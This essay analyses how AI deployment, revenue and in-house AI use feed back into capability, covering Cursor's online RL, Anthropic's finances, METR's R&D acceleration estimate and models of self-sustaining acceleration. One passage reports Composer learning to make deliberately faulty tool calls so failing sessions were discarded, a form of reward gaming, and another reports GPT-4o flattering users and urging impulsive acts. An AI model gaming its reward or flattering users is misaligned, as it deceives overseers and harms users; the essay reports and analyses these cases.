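Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described retraining in unusual detail. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor used reinforcement learning (RL) in 2025 to train the model on programmers' responses. RL makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward.

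Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 0.25. The reward Cursor actually used is more complicated and takes account of the suggestion's size, among other things.

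Cursor's Tab model handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed at most two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions would have barely changed if the number of requests stayed the same. Tab had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which spares programmers many interruptions but is little evidence that the model could write code it could not write before.

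In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, an agent that can edit files and run commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Users work with the current version, and the editor records how they respond to it.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens from these sessions into rewards.
3. A training run adjusts the model's weights.
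4. Automatic tests check that the new version is not worse than the old one.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it, and the cycle starts again.

In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These improvements are small, but they could add up if a company repeats the cycle several times a day. Cursor does not report how many cycles went into the comparison, or whether later cycles produced gains as large.

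### What can go wrong

The loop requires feedback on whether the model's work was good, and users rarely give it explicitly. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open reproduction of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer does not accept it within ten seconds. If a programmer takes longer than that to read a good suggestion, the loop trains the model not to make it.

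Signals also arrive later as jobs get longer. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before anyone looks at the result. They also expect each judgement to be clearer, because it will be about finished work. Signals are much scarcer when the job is running a whole business. A thousand agents that each ran a shop for five months would produce a thousand final results, while Tab receives that many requests in about a fifth of a second.

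Flaws in how sessions are filtered or rewarded can teach a model unwanted behaviour. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer used a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a faulty call on purpose when it was likely to fail, so that the session would be discarded and it would avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

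Privacy protections keep many records out of training. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from April 24 the company would train on individual users' sessions with Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. The change does not apply to business and enterprise customers. GitHub reports that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates for Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages, but gives no figures.

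Banks and ministries that depend heavily on AI have strong reasons to insist on similar terms. If they do, an AI system deeply embedded in one of them could accumulate detailed notes on the institution while adding almost nothing to the training of its successor model.

### The over-agreeable update of April 2025

Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

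OpenAI's standard tests of the GPT-4o update looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because the trial users liked it. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback.

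Composer's tricks made it less useful, so users had a reason to complain. Flattery is harder to correct through user feedback because users may reward it. More thumbs-up data of the same kind would probably have made GPT-4o worse. But use also exposed the flattery. OpenAI's own tests had missed it, and the company recognised it within days of the release.

### Does more output make AI more capable?

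*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models this kind of loop for a whole economy. Either people or machines perform each task, and the work generates data about the task. These data, which never wear out in the model, make AI more productive at that task and sometimes at similar ones. Firms then automate more tasks, and the extra output generates more data.

The outcome depends on whether the economy can also build more machines. If the stock of machines is fixed, automation may begin quickly but eventually slows. Where it does reach nearly all tasks, the share left to people shrinks as a power of time. If that share were proportional to 1/t, for example, each halving would take twice as long as the last. If firms can keep investing in machines, output in the model reaches infinity in finite time. Physical limits would prevent that, but the result shows that data and investment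 together can have a much larger effect than data alone.

The model supports a link between embedding and capability less strongly than it first seems to, because work by people produces data too. As Farboodi and colleagues put it, labour “trains its own replacement”. An AI company could record accountants at work for a year even if none of their employers relied on its system. The company needs access to the workplace, and deployment is one way to get it.

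Researchers also disagree about how much a shortage of data would matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes data as one term in its condition for self-sustaining acceleration. It cites several researchers who think a lack of good data could hold AI back, and others who argue that better algorithms mostly let developers get more out of the data they have.

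### Training without customers

Developers can also simulate the experience. Even Cursor trains its coding models mainly in simulated programming environments, which Jackson and colleagues say has worked very well. To train a model that suggests edits, GitHub had an automatic grader judge the model's suggestions on code that no user had labelled. Other companies are building imitation offices, with an email inbox, a chat program and a web browser, where an AI system can practise a whole job.

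A developer could pay for many collections of assignments to train its AI system on before it had any customers. One such collection, the *Continual Learning Exam*, has 600 assignments written by more than 50 professionals, with 19 imitation applications and over 16,000 marking criteria. The *Exam* suggests using this material for training as well as testing.

A company can also gain capability by building on someone else's model. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from another company, according to Rush in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Composer 2's basic abilities therefore did not come from Cursor's users, although their reactions may have refined the model.

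Jackson and colleagues think users are the hardest part of deployment to simulate. A program can reproduce a computer almost exactly, but a simulated customer behaves only as its designers expect. This suggests that deployment adds least to skills such as hacking, where a developer can build a realistic target and check the result automatically. It should add more to skills that depend on how people and institutions respond. Records of real use could also improve the simulations.

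A company could measure what use contributes by training the same base model twice with equal computing power, once on simulated tasks alone and once with user records added. Neither Cursor nor GitHub reports such a comparison in its accounts of training on user data. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, data and computing power. Outsiders with that breakdown would still need to know how much the next model improves when the number of users doubles.

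## Does a more capable system win more deployment, and does that pay for more capability?

Users give an AI company money as well as data. In the economic loop Bales describes, that money pays for better models, so capability and deployment could raise each other even if the company never trained on usage data. The technical loop can run without customers if a company uses a new model to help build its successor.

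### From capability to revenue

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Firms that pay more for AI are probably getting something more useful from it. He added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini because its sales are hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

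Most of the speed-up came from Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total grew faster. Todd left open whether Anthropic could keep up that pace once it had no more market share to take.

Later figures suggest that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, about two and a half times the first quarter's. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter. Growth of 45% a quarter comes to about 4.4-fold a year, much closer to OpenAI's earlier rate than to Anthropic's. A single quarter is thin evidence, and Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again.

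He attributes the slowdown partly to users disliking several of Anthropic's models that year and to how impressive OpenAI's Astra was, which supports the link between capability and revenue. But he also mentions the season and concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model, which are unrelated to capability.

This is evidence about how models do relative to their rivals. A customer who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI changes both companies' revenue but not the total amount of AI deployment. Todd's combined totals are better evidence that more capable AI is given more work overall, but they can't isolate the effect of capability either, since prices and the software around the models also changed in those years.

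### What revenue leaves out

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of embedding, which includes how hard it would be for people to take work back from an AI system. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay based on usage. Many of these businesses can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in the second quarter alone.

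A customer may find it easy to end a contract with an AI provider but hard to have people do the work again. For example, a software firm that depends on AI agents could switch from Claude to a competitor's model in a week. Anthropic would lose the revenue, but the firm would depend on AI as much as before.

Revenue can also grow much faster than the computing power behind it. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers in the first half of 2026, 2.35 times as much as a year earlier. Revenue rose 14-fold, so revenue per dollar of that cost rose about sixfold. Because chips and software also became more efficient, the deployed copies may have done considerably more than 2.35 times as much work, but the computing power available to them probably grew far less than revenue did.

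### From revenue to computing power

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the financial disclosure required before a US company can sell shares to the public, on October 26. It reports that in the first half of the year the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, equal to about 60% of its revenue and four times what it spent on serving customers. Most of this money goes into improving later models and adds little to the access of the copies that customers are using now.

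Anthropic's business has only recently been able to pay for its own computing. Tully writes that the company earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing power in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic plans to spend far more than its customers currently pay. Accounts of the filing give different totals for its commitments, partly because they count different contracts. Kahn gives at least $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Tully counts $630 billion in seven contracts, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel, and Mowshowitz puts the total at about $800 billion. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $67 billion a year, so even the lowest total would take about seven years of revenue to pay.

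Investors are covering the gap because they expect growth. In May they put $65 billion into Anthropic in a single round, nearly 19 times the $3.45 billion in free cash flow that its business produced in six months. Tully reports that the share sale was expected to raise another $100 billion. However, customers have paid for most of the computing Anthropic has used so far. By Mowshowitz's count, the company has raised $141 billion from investors and still holds $131 billion, which mainly backs future orders.

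The loop therefore depends on expected deployment as well as actual deployment. Investors could pay for a company's chips before it has many customers if they expect its next model to be valuable. They could also lose confidence and stop paying while sales are still rising.

The commitments also encourage deployment, because a company that has to pay for chips whether or not anyone uses them has a strong reason to look for more work for its models. Anthropic tells investors it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and it offers businesses cheaper tokens in return for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

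Anthropic can outbid a competitor for a data centre, but the industry as a whole can add computing power only as fast as suppliers can build chips and power stations. Todd noted that the price of computing power, which had been falling by about 30% a year, rose by about 30% in four months. If every AI company spends its growing revenue on the same limited supply of chips, part of that spending raises the price without adding computing power.

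It is clearer that more computing power leads to more capability. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, models trained with more computing power scored higher at every inference budget. Todd considers an unusually large training run one of the two most plausible reasons Anthropic's Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend on coding tasks.

### Models at work inside the company

The shortest version of the loop involves no customers. It runs through *internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it. A new model can start writing code for its successor on its first day of internal use, and if the company never releases it, it may not be embedded in the wider economy at all.

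A system's access can still be very valuable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company says it would normally take two or three days.

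In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

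Coding is also only part of the job. If a researcher spends half of each week on code and an agent cuts that time to zero, the researcher can complete at most twice as many projects of the same kind. The gain can be larger if faster coding makes new kinds of projects worthwhile. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of software errors in April 2026. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so the work would probably never have been done without Claude.

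Other results from Anthropic show that its models are strong at speeding up code. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Evidence about judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had made an unhelpful choice and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion over the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The researchers were bound to do badly in this comparison because Anthropic had selected only moments when they chose poorly.

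OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally has risen a hundredfold. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%, but we can infer little from the rise about how large it is now. A chip running a coding agent cannot run an experiment at the same time, so OpenAI must think the agents' work is worth giving up many experiments.

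### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Both companies sell the models they are praising, so outside evidence matters. The most detailed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

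METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the METR team was not unanimous.

The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The estimate depends heavily on how METR analyses the scores.

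| Basis of the estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted about as well. The 1.4 figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later improvement look larger than it was. However, scores from unreleased models made a lasting change of pace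 look more likely than a single jump.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the rate of improvement had doubled, AI would be adding 0.8 times the original rate, and without AI Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the rate were only 1.3 times the original, AI would be adding 0.24 times the original rate.

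Outsiders cannot check the 80%. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. METR also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic withdrew from that part midway. Brinsa adds that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

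### Why a large speed-up at the desk becomes a small one overall

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing, and cited research showing that people tend to answer such questions inaccurately.

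Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a twelvefold gain for each researcher and a twofold gain for the company could still both be roughly right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Capability in this account depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Let a be the old growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, c the growth rate of training compute, and a′ the new rate for algorithms. If total progress doubles while c stays the same, then

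a′ + c = 2(a + c), so a′ ÷ a = 2 + c ÷ a.

Algorithmic progress would have to speed up 2.5-fold if computing power had been contributing half as much as algorithms, and threefold if it had been contributing equally. Cotra uses a range of two- to threefold to allow for uncertainty about the total speed-up and AI's part in it.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of labour if the supply of chips is fixed. Two to three times the progress then requires labour to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Useful ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

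The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a gain of 2.7 to 4.8 times would be enough, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The estimate of ten is also far above earlier ones. Some months earlier, Todd cited an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which Todd thought would speed up progress only about 1.2-fold. Either the models' usefulness rose very quickly during 2026 or one of these estimates is wrong. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

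METR mostly found AI helping people with research. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon. Epoch AI's test is consistent with this, since models given thousands of GPU-hours failed to match a recent training method developed by humans. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. That helps a company whose staff have more ideas than time, but it will help less once experiments have to wait for chips.

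I think there is good evidence of a real acceleration inside Anthropic, but these numbers vary too much to establish its size. It could plausibly be a third of what the headline figure suggests.

### Slow adoption outside the company

METR's finding concerns one company and tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the finding applies to more complex real-world work.

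Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan restated the case for slow effects in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and that models will keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the models, and think this will determine how soon AI affects the world. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended work.

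A survey of business executives supports them. Nine in ten said that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment.

A capable model can produce work faster than organisations can act on it, as has happened in software security. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of a project called Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. The slow part of the work used to be finding flaws and is now fixing them, and a discovery protects users only after someone installs a fix. Anthropic expects human review to delay its own development in a similar way if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it.

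The 14-fold rise in revenue can be consistent with the survey. Anthropic's revenue of $67 billion a year is only about 0.06% of the world economy, so it can multiply several times before most firms notice any effect. It is also concentrated. Tully reports that 11,900 businesses were each spending more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from 950 in September 2025. These are still a tiny fraction of the world's firms, so a survey that counts every firm equally will mostly cover firms that spend less.

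Some customers may also be paying for AI that hasn't benefited them yet. A firm might spend a year testing agents and reorganising its work before its output changes. This revenue is fragile because a firm that sees no benefit can stop paying. The survey therefore casts more doubt on how long the revenue will last than on whether it is real.

### Fast capability with slow impact

The researcher Tom Davidson distinguishes *capability takeoff*, a rapid rise in what AI systems can do, from *impact takeoff*, a rapid rise in their effects on the world. METR's assessment is evidence about capability, and the executives' answers are evidence about impact. A company could start improving its models twice as fast while most offices work much as they did the year before, so Kapoor and colleagues could be right about offices even if METR is right about Anthropic.

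Such a gap can open more easily when an AI company deploys its models internally. A bank has to satisfy its regulators and retrain its staff before it gives an agent important work, while an AI company can give its engineers a new model the day it is ready. The engineers know the model's weaknesses and can often test the code it writes immediately.

The gap cannot widen indefinitely if the company needs customers to pay for its chips. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing 4.4-fold a year, it would pass $290 billion after one year and $1.2 trillion after two, and reach about $5.7 trillion after three, roughly 5% of today's world output. No company could earn that much from programmers and early enthusiasts alone. Banks, hospitals and factories would also have to hand over a great deal of work to AI, and the survey gives little reason to expect them to do so that quickly.

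If they do not, revenue growth will slow well before then, but Anthropic will still owe payments on its non-cancellable contracts. It would have to find the money elsewhere or spend less on research, unless its models were by then improving the algorithms fast enough to make up for having fewer chips.

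## When would this feedback sustain itself?

Whether better algorithms could make up for missing chips depends on how much further improvement each improvement in AI produces. The feedback fades if each improvement leads to a smaller one, and grows if each leads to a larger one.

### A loop around one fixed model

We start with a model whose weights stay the same. On the logarithmic scales of the earlier worked example, where each unit is a factor of ten, let C₀ be stand-alone capability, C effective capability and E embedding. Then

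C = C₀ + aE and E = E₀ + bC.

Here a is what one more unit of embedding adds to effective capability, b is what one more unit of effective capability adds to embedding, and E₀ covers embedding that has nothing to do with capability, such as a government subsidy for AI in hospitals. Putting the second equation into the first gives

C = C₀ + aE₀ + abC, so C = (C₀ + aE₀) ÷ (1 − ab).

The product ab is the *loop gain*, the size of a change after one trip round the loop relative to its original size. Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, so the loop gain is 0.2, and a company switches to a model that is one unit more capable. Embedding rises by 0.4, and the extra access adds 0.2 to effective capability. The next two trips add 0.04 and 0.008. The total comes to 1.25 units, an 18-fold gain instead of the tenfold gain from the better model alone. The total would be 2 units with a loop gain of 0.5, and 10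 units with a loop gain of 0.9. At 1 or above, every trip adds at least as much as the one before, so capability and embedding keep rising.

AISI's hacking tests gave elasticities of about 0.2 to 0.65 for extra computing power. If access grows in proportion to embedding, these are values of a, and b would have to be between about 1.5 and 5 for the loop gain to reach 1. That means a system ten times as capable would have to gain 35 to 100,000 times as much embedding. This could happen for a while when AI does very little of the world's work, but it can't go on for long because AI's share of that work can't exceed 100%, so with a fixed model the loop probably settles.

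### Why growth needs a different test

Research is different because its results accumulate. An algorithm discovered in March still works in April, so even a weak loop produces progress indefinitely, and the important question is whether that progress speeds up.

Cunningham and colleagues measure algorithmic efficiency, A, by how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Matching GPT-2 now takes about one 700th of the compute it took in 2019. Suppose a 1% rise in A makes new improvements arrive ε% faster. The elasticity ε then determines how growth changes if nobody adds more people or chips.

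| ε | Percentage growth rate after A has risen 16-fold | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A quarter of what it was | 1.41 times as long | Growth fizzles out |
| 1 | Unchanged | The same | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | Four times what it was | 0.71 times as long | Self-sustaining acceleration |

In industries from farming to semiconductors, ε has been well below 1, and steady progress has required more and more researchers. Studies of AI software reach a similar result if they leave out AI's own contribution to research.

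That help creates a second route. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help to find better algorithms. Let q be the percentage rise in capability from 1% better algorithms, and p the percentage rise in the speed of discovery from 1% more capability. Going once round this loop multiplies the two, so 1% better algorithms speed up discovery by pq%. Algorithms also affect discovery directly, by an elasticity s, which can be negative because researchers use up the easy ideas. The two effects add, and progress accelerates by itself if

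s + pq > 1.

With s = 0.2, q = 2 and p = 0.3, the sum is 0.8 and growth slows. If models become more useful for research and p rises to 0.45, the sum is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

Full automation is not part of the condition. In this model, a machine able to design better machines would not bring about an intelligence explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" do so.

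### When output pays for chips

Embedding affects the calculation once AI systems earn money that can pay for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues add these purchases to their model, which then requires five more elasticities.

| Symbol | A 1% rise in this | has this percentage effect on |
|---|---|---|
| y | AI capability | Economic output |
| t | Training compute | AI capability |
| d | Data | AI capability |
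| x | Computing power for experiments | The speed of algorithmic discovery |
| z | Computing power for running AI researchers | The speed of algorithmic discovery |

Progress now accelerates by itself if

pq ÷ (1 − s) + y(t + d) + qy(x + z) ÷ (1 − s) > 1.

The term pq ÷ (1 − s) represents AI improving algorithms. Dividing by 1 − s accounts for ideas getting easier or harder to find, so an s of −1 halves the term and an s of 0.5 doubles it. In y(t + d), capable systems raise output, which pays for larger training runs and more data. Those can raise capability even if nobody finds a better algorithm. In the last term, output pays for experiments and running more AI researchers, who find algorithms that raise capability.

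Suppose s = 0, p = 0.3, q = t = 2, d = 0, and x + z = 0.5. If y = 0.1, the three terms are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, which total 0.9. If y = 0.2, they are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which total 1.2. Half of that 1.2 comes from AI research and half from the money that AI earns, and neither would be enough alone.

So y matters a great deal, and it depends on whose output we mean. For the whole economy it is probably still small, given how few executives report any effect on their firms, while for a single AI company it is clearly positive. But the formula assumes that 1% more output leads to 1% more spending on each input at unchanged prices, and the industry as a whole cannot buy many more chips without raising their price. Local opposition also makes data centres harder to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 US projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months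 of 2026.

The formula is a special case of a rule that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek derived in 2026 for any number of things that grow together. We can make a table showing how much faster each one accumulates when any of them is 1% larger. For example, with only algorithms and chips, a 1% increase in either might speed up its own accumulation by 0.6% and the other's by 0.5%. If both are 1% larger, both accumulate 1.1% faster. Applying the table repeatedly brings the changes into fixed proportions (here equal ones), after which each round multiplies them all by the same number, called the dominant eigenvalue. Growth accelerates if this number is above 1. Here it is 1.1, whereas algorithms or chips alone would give only 0.6.

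Davidson and his co-authors also considered research tasks that are hard to automate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) finds that such tasks need not prevent an intelligence explosion if the automation of software and hardware research advances fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

### Where the 15% comes from

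Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop through algorithms using the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that also appears in METR's assessment of Anthropic. They split the loop into three factors, and growth accelerates if

(return to research) × (research gain per index point) × (index points from better algorithms) > 1.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research staff and chips for experiments have also roughly tripled. For the last factor, they found that the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.72. They assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute does. The research gain per index point must then be more than

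1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15, or 15%.

The feedback would sustain itself if each point on the index made research 15% more productive. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the index rises by about 4.5 points. At 15% a point, compounded, that rise roughly doubles research productivity, which is just enough to produce the next doubling of efficiency in the same time. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach this threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

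The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% a point. The strength of the loop is then about 0.56, where 1 would sustain acceleration.

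The 9% could be too low for the latest points, because it is an average over more than a year and they have probably been worth more than the earliest ones. It could also be too high, since engineers tend to overstate their gains and faster engineers still have to wait for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumed, making labour four times as productive only doubles research output, which comes to about 4% a point.

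The threshold is uncertain too. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. A return of 1.9 would lower the threshold to 8%, which a gain of 9% would exceed. This calculation only tests how sensitive the result is, because Ho and Whitfill measured returns to labour alone. Their uncertainty ranges also extend below 1 in two of the three areas. Computing power was growing fast in the years they studied, which may have made researchers look more productive than they were.

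The calibration also leaves out the economic loops, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be slower. If the money AI earns added 0.3 to the sum, the loop through algorithms would need a strength of only 0.7, and the threshold would fall to about 11%. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

### What a weaker loop does

A loop that cannot sustain acceleration can still make progress much faster. Suppose that growth in staff and chips alone would make capability grow at a rate g, and that the loop feeds back a fraction ℓ of whatever growth there is. Total growth G then settles where

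G = g + ℓG, so G = g ÷ (1 − ℓ).

This is the formula for the fixed model again, now with growth rates in place of levels.

| Strength of the loop (ℓ) | Growth compared with having no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | Never settles |

The best-known sceptical estimate, near the top of the table, comes from the futurist Ramez Naam (2026). In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and admits he might be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

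With a loop that weak, AI would be adding 11% to 25% to the rate of progress. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is that the pace has doubled, with about 80% of the increase due to AI. That implies a stronger loop, at 0.4. The bottom of METR's range implies a little under 0.2, which is within Naam's range. Naam may therefore be right, but only if the true speed-up is near the lowest figure METR considers plausible. These conversions assume that growth has had time to settle. If AI's help has increased too recently for that, the present pace understates the strength of the loop.

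The table also shows that there might be little warning, because going from 0.1 to 0.2 barely changes growth, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It compares how much a small improvement in AI helps later research with how much harder the next improvement has become:

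reproduction number = (fraction of the help that gets through) × (potential help) ÷ (added difficulty).

Suppose a slightly better model could raise research productivity by 4%, half of this survives testing, review and training, and the next step is 3% harder. The reproduction number is 0.5 × 4 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67, so each improvement's effects die out over successive generations. If the company gets better at checking and using what its models produce, and 90% survives, the number rises to 1.2 without any change in the model. People can still do much of the work at that point, because Burtsev's fraction depends on how efficiently a company uses AI-generated research, not on how much of the work people do.

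Such losses are a reason to doubt a runaway process. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) accepts that self-improvement is real and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but argues that self-improvement does not lead to a fast takeoff. Small losses compound, so if coding, experiments, review and training each lose a fifth of the potential gain, only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% is left, and a reproduction number that would have been 2 falls to 0.8. The losses could shrink if AI took over some of the testing and review, as long as it did them well enough that errors didn't pile up.

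In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on staff and chips speeds up research without changing the reproduction number, because the company gains help from AI faster but also uses up the easy ideas faster. A company below the threshold can therefore progress very quickly, and one that has just crossed it may look no different from before. An observer can't determine from the pace of benchmark scores alone whether a company has crossed the threshold.

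### Can a whole field accelerate when no company does?

Companies also learn from each other through published papers, departing staff and open models. Suppose we replace the algorithms and chips in the earlier example with two companies, and each company's improvements raise its own later progress by 0.6 and the other's by 0.5. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, so the field can sustain its own acceleration even though each company would be far below the threshold if it learned nothing from the other.

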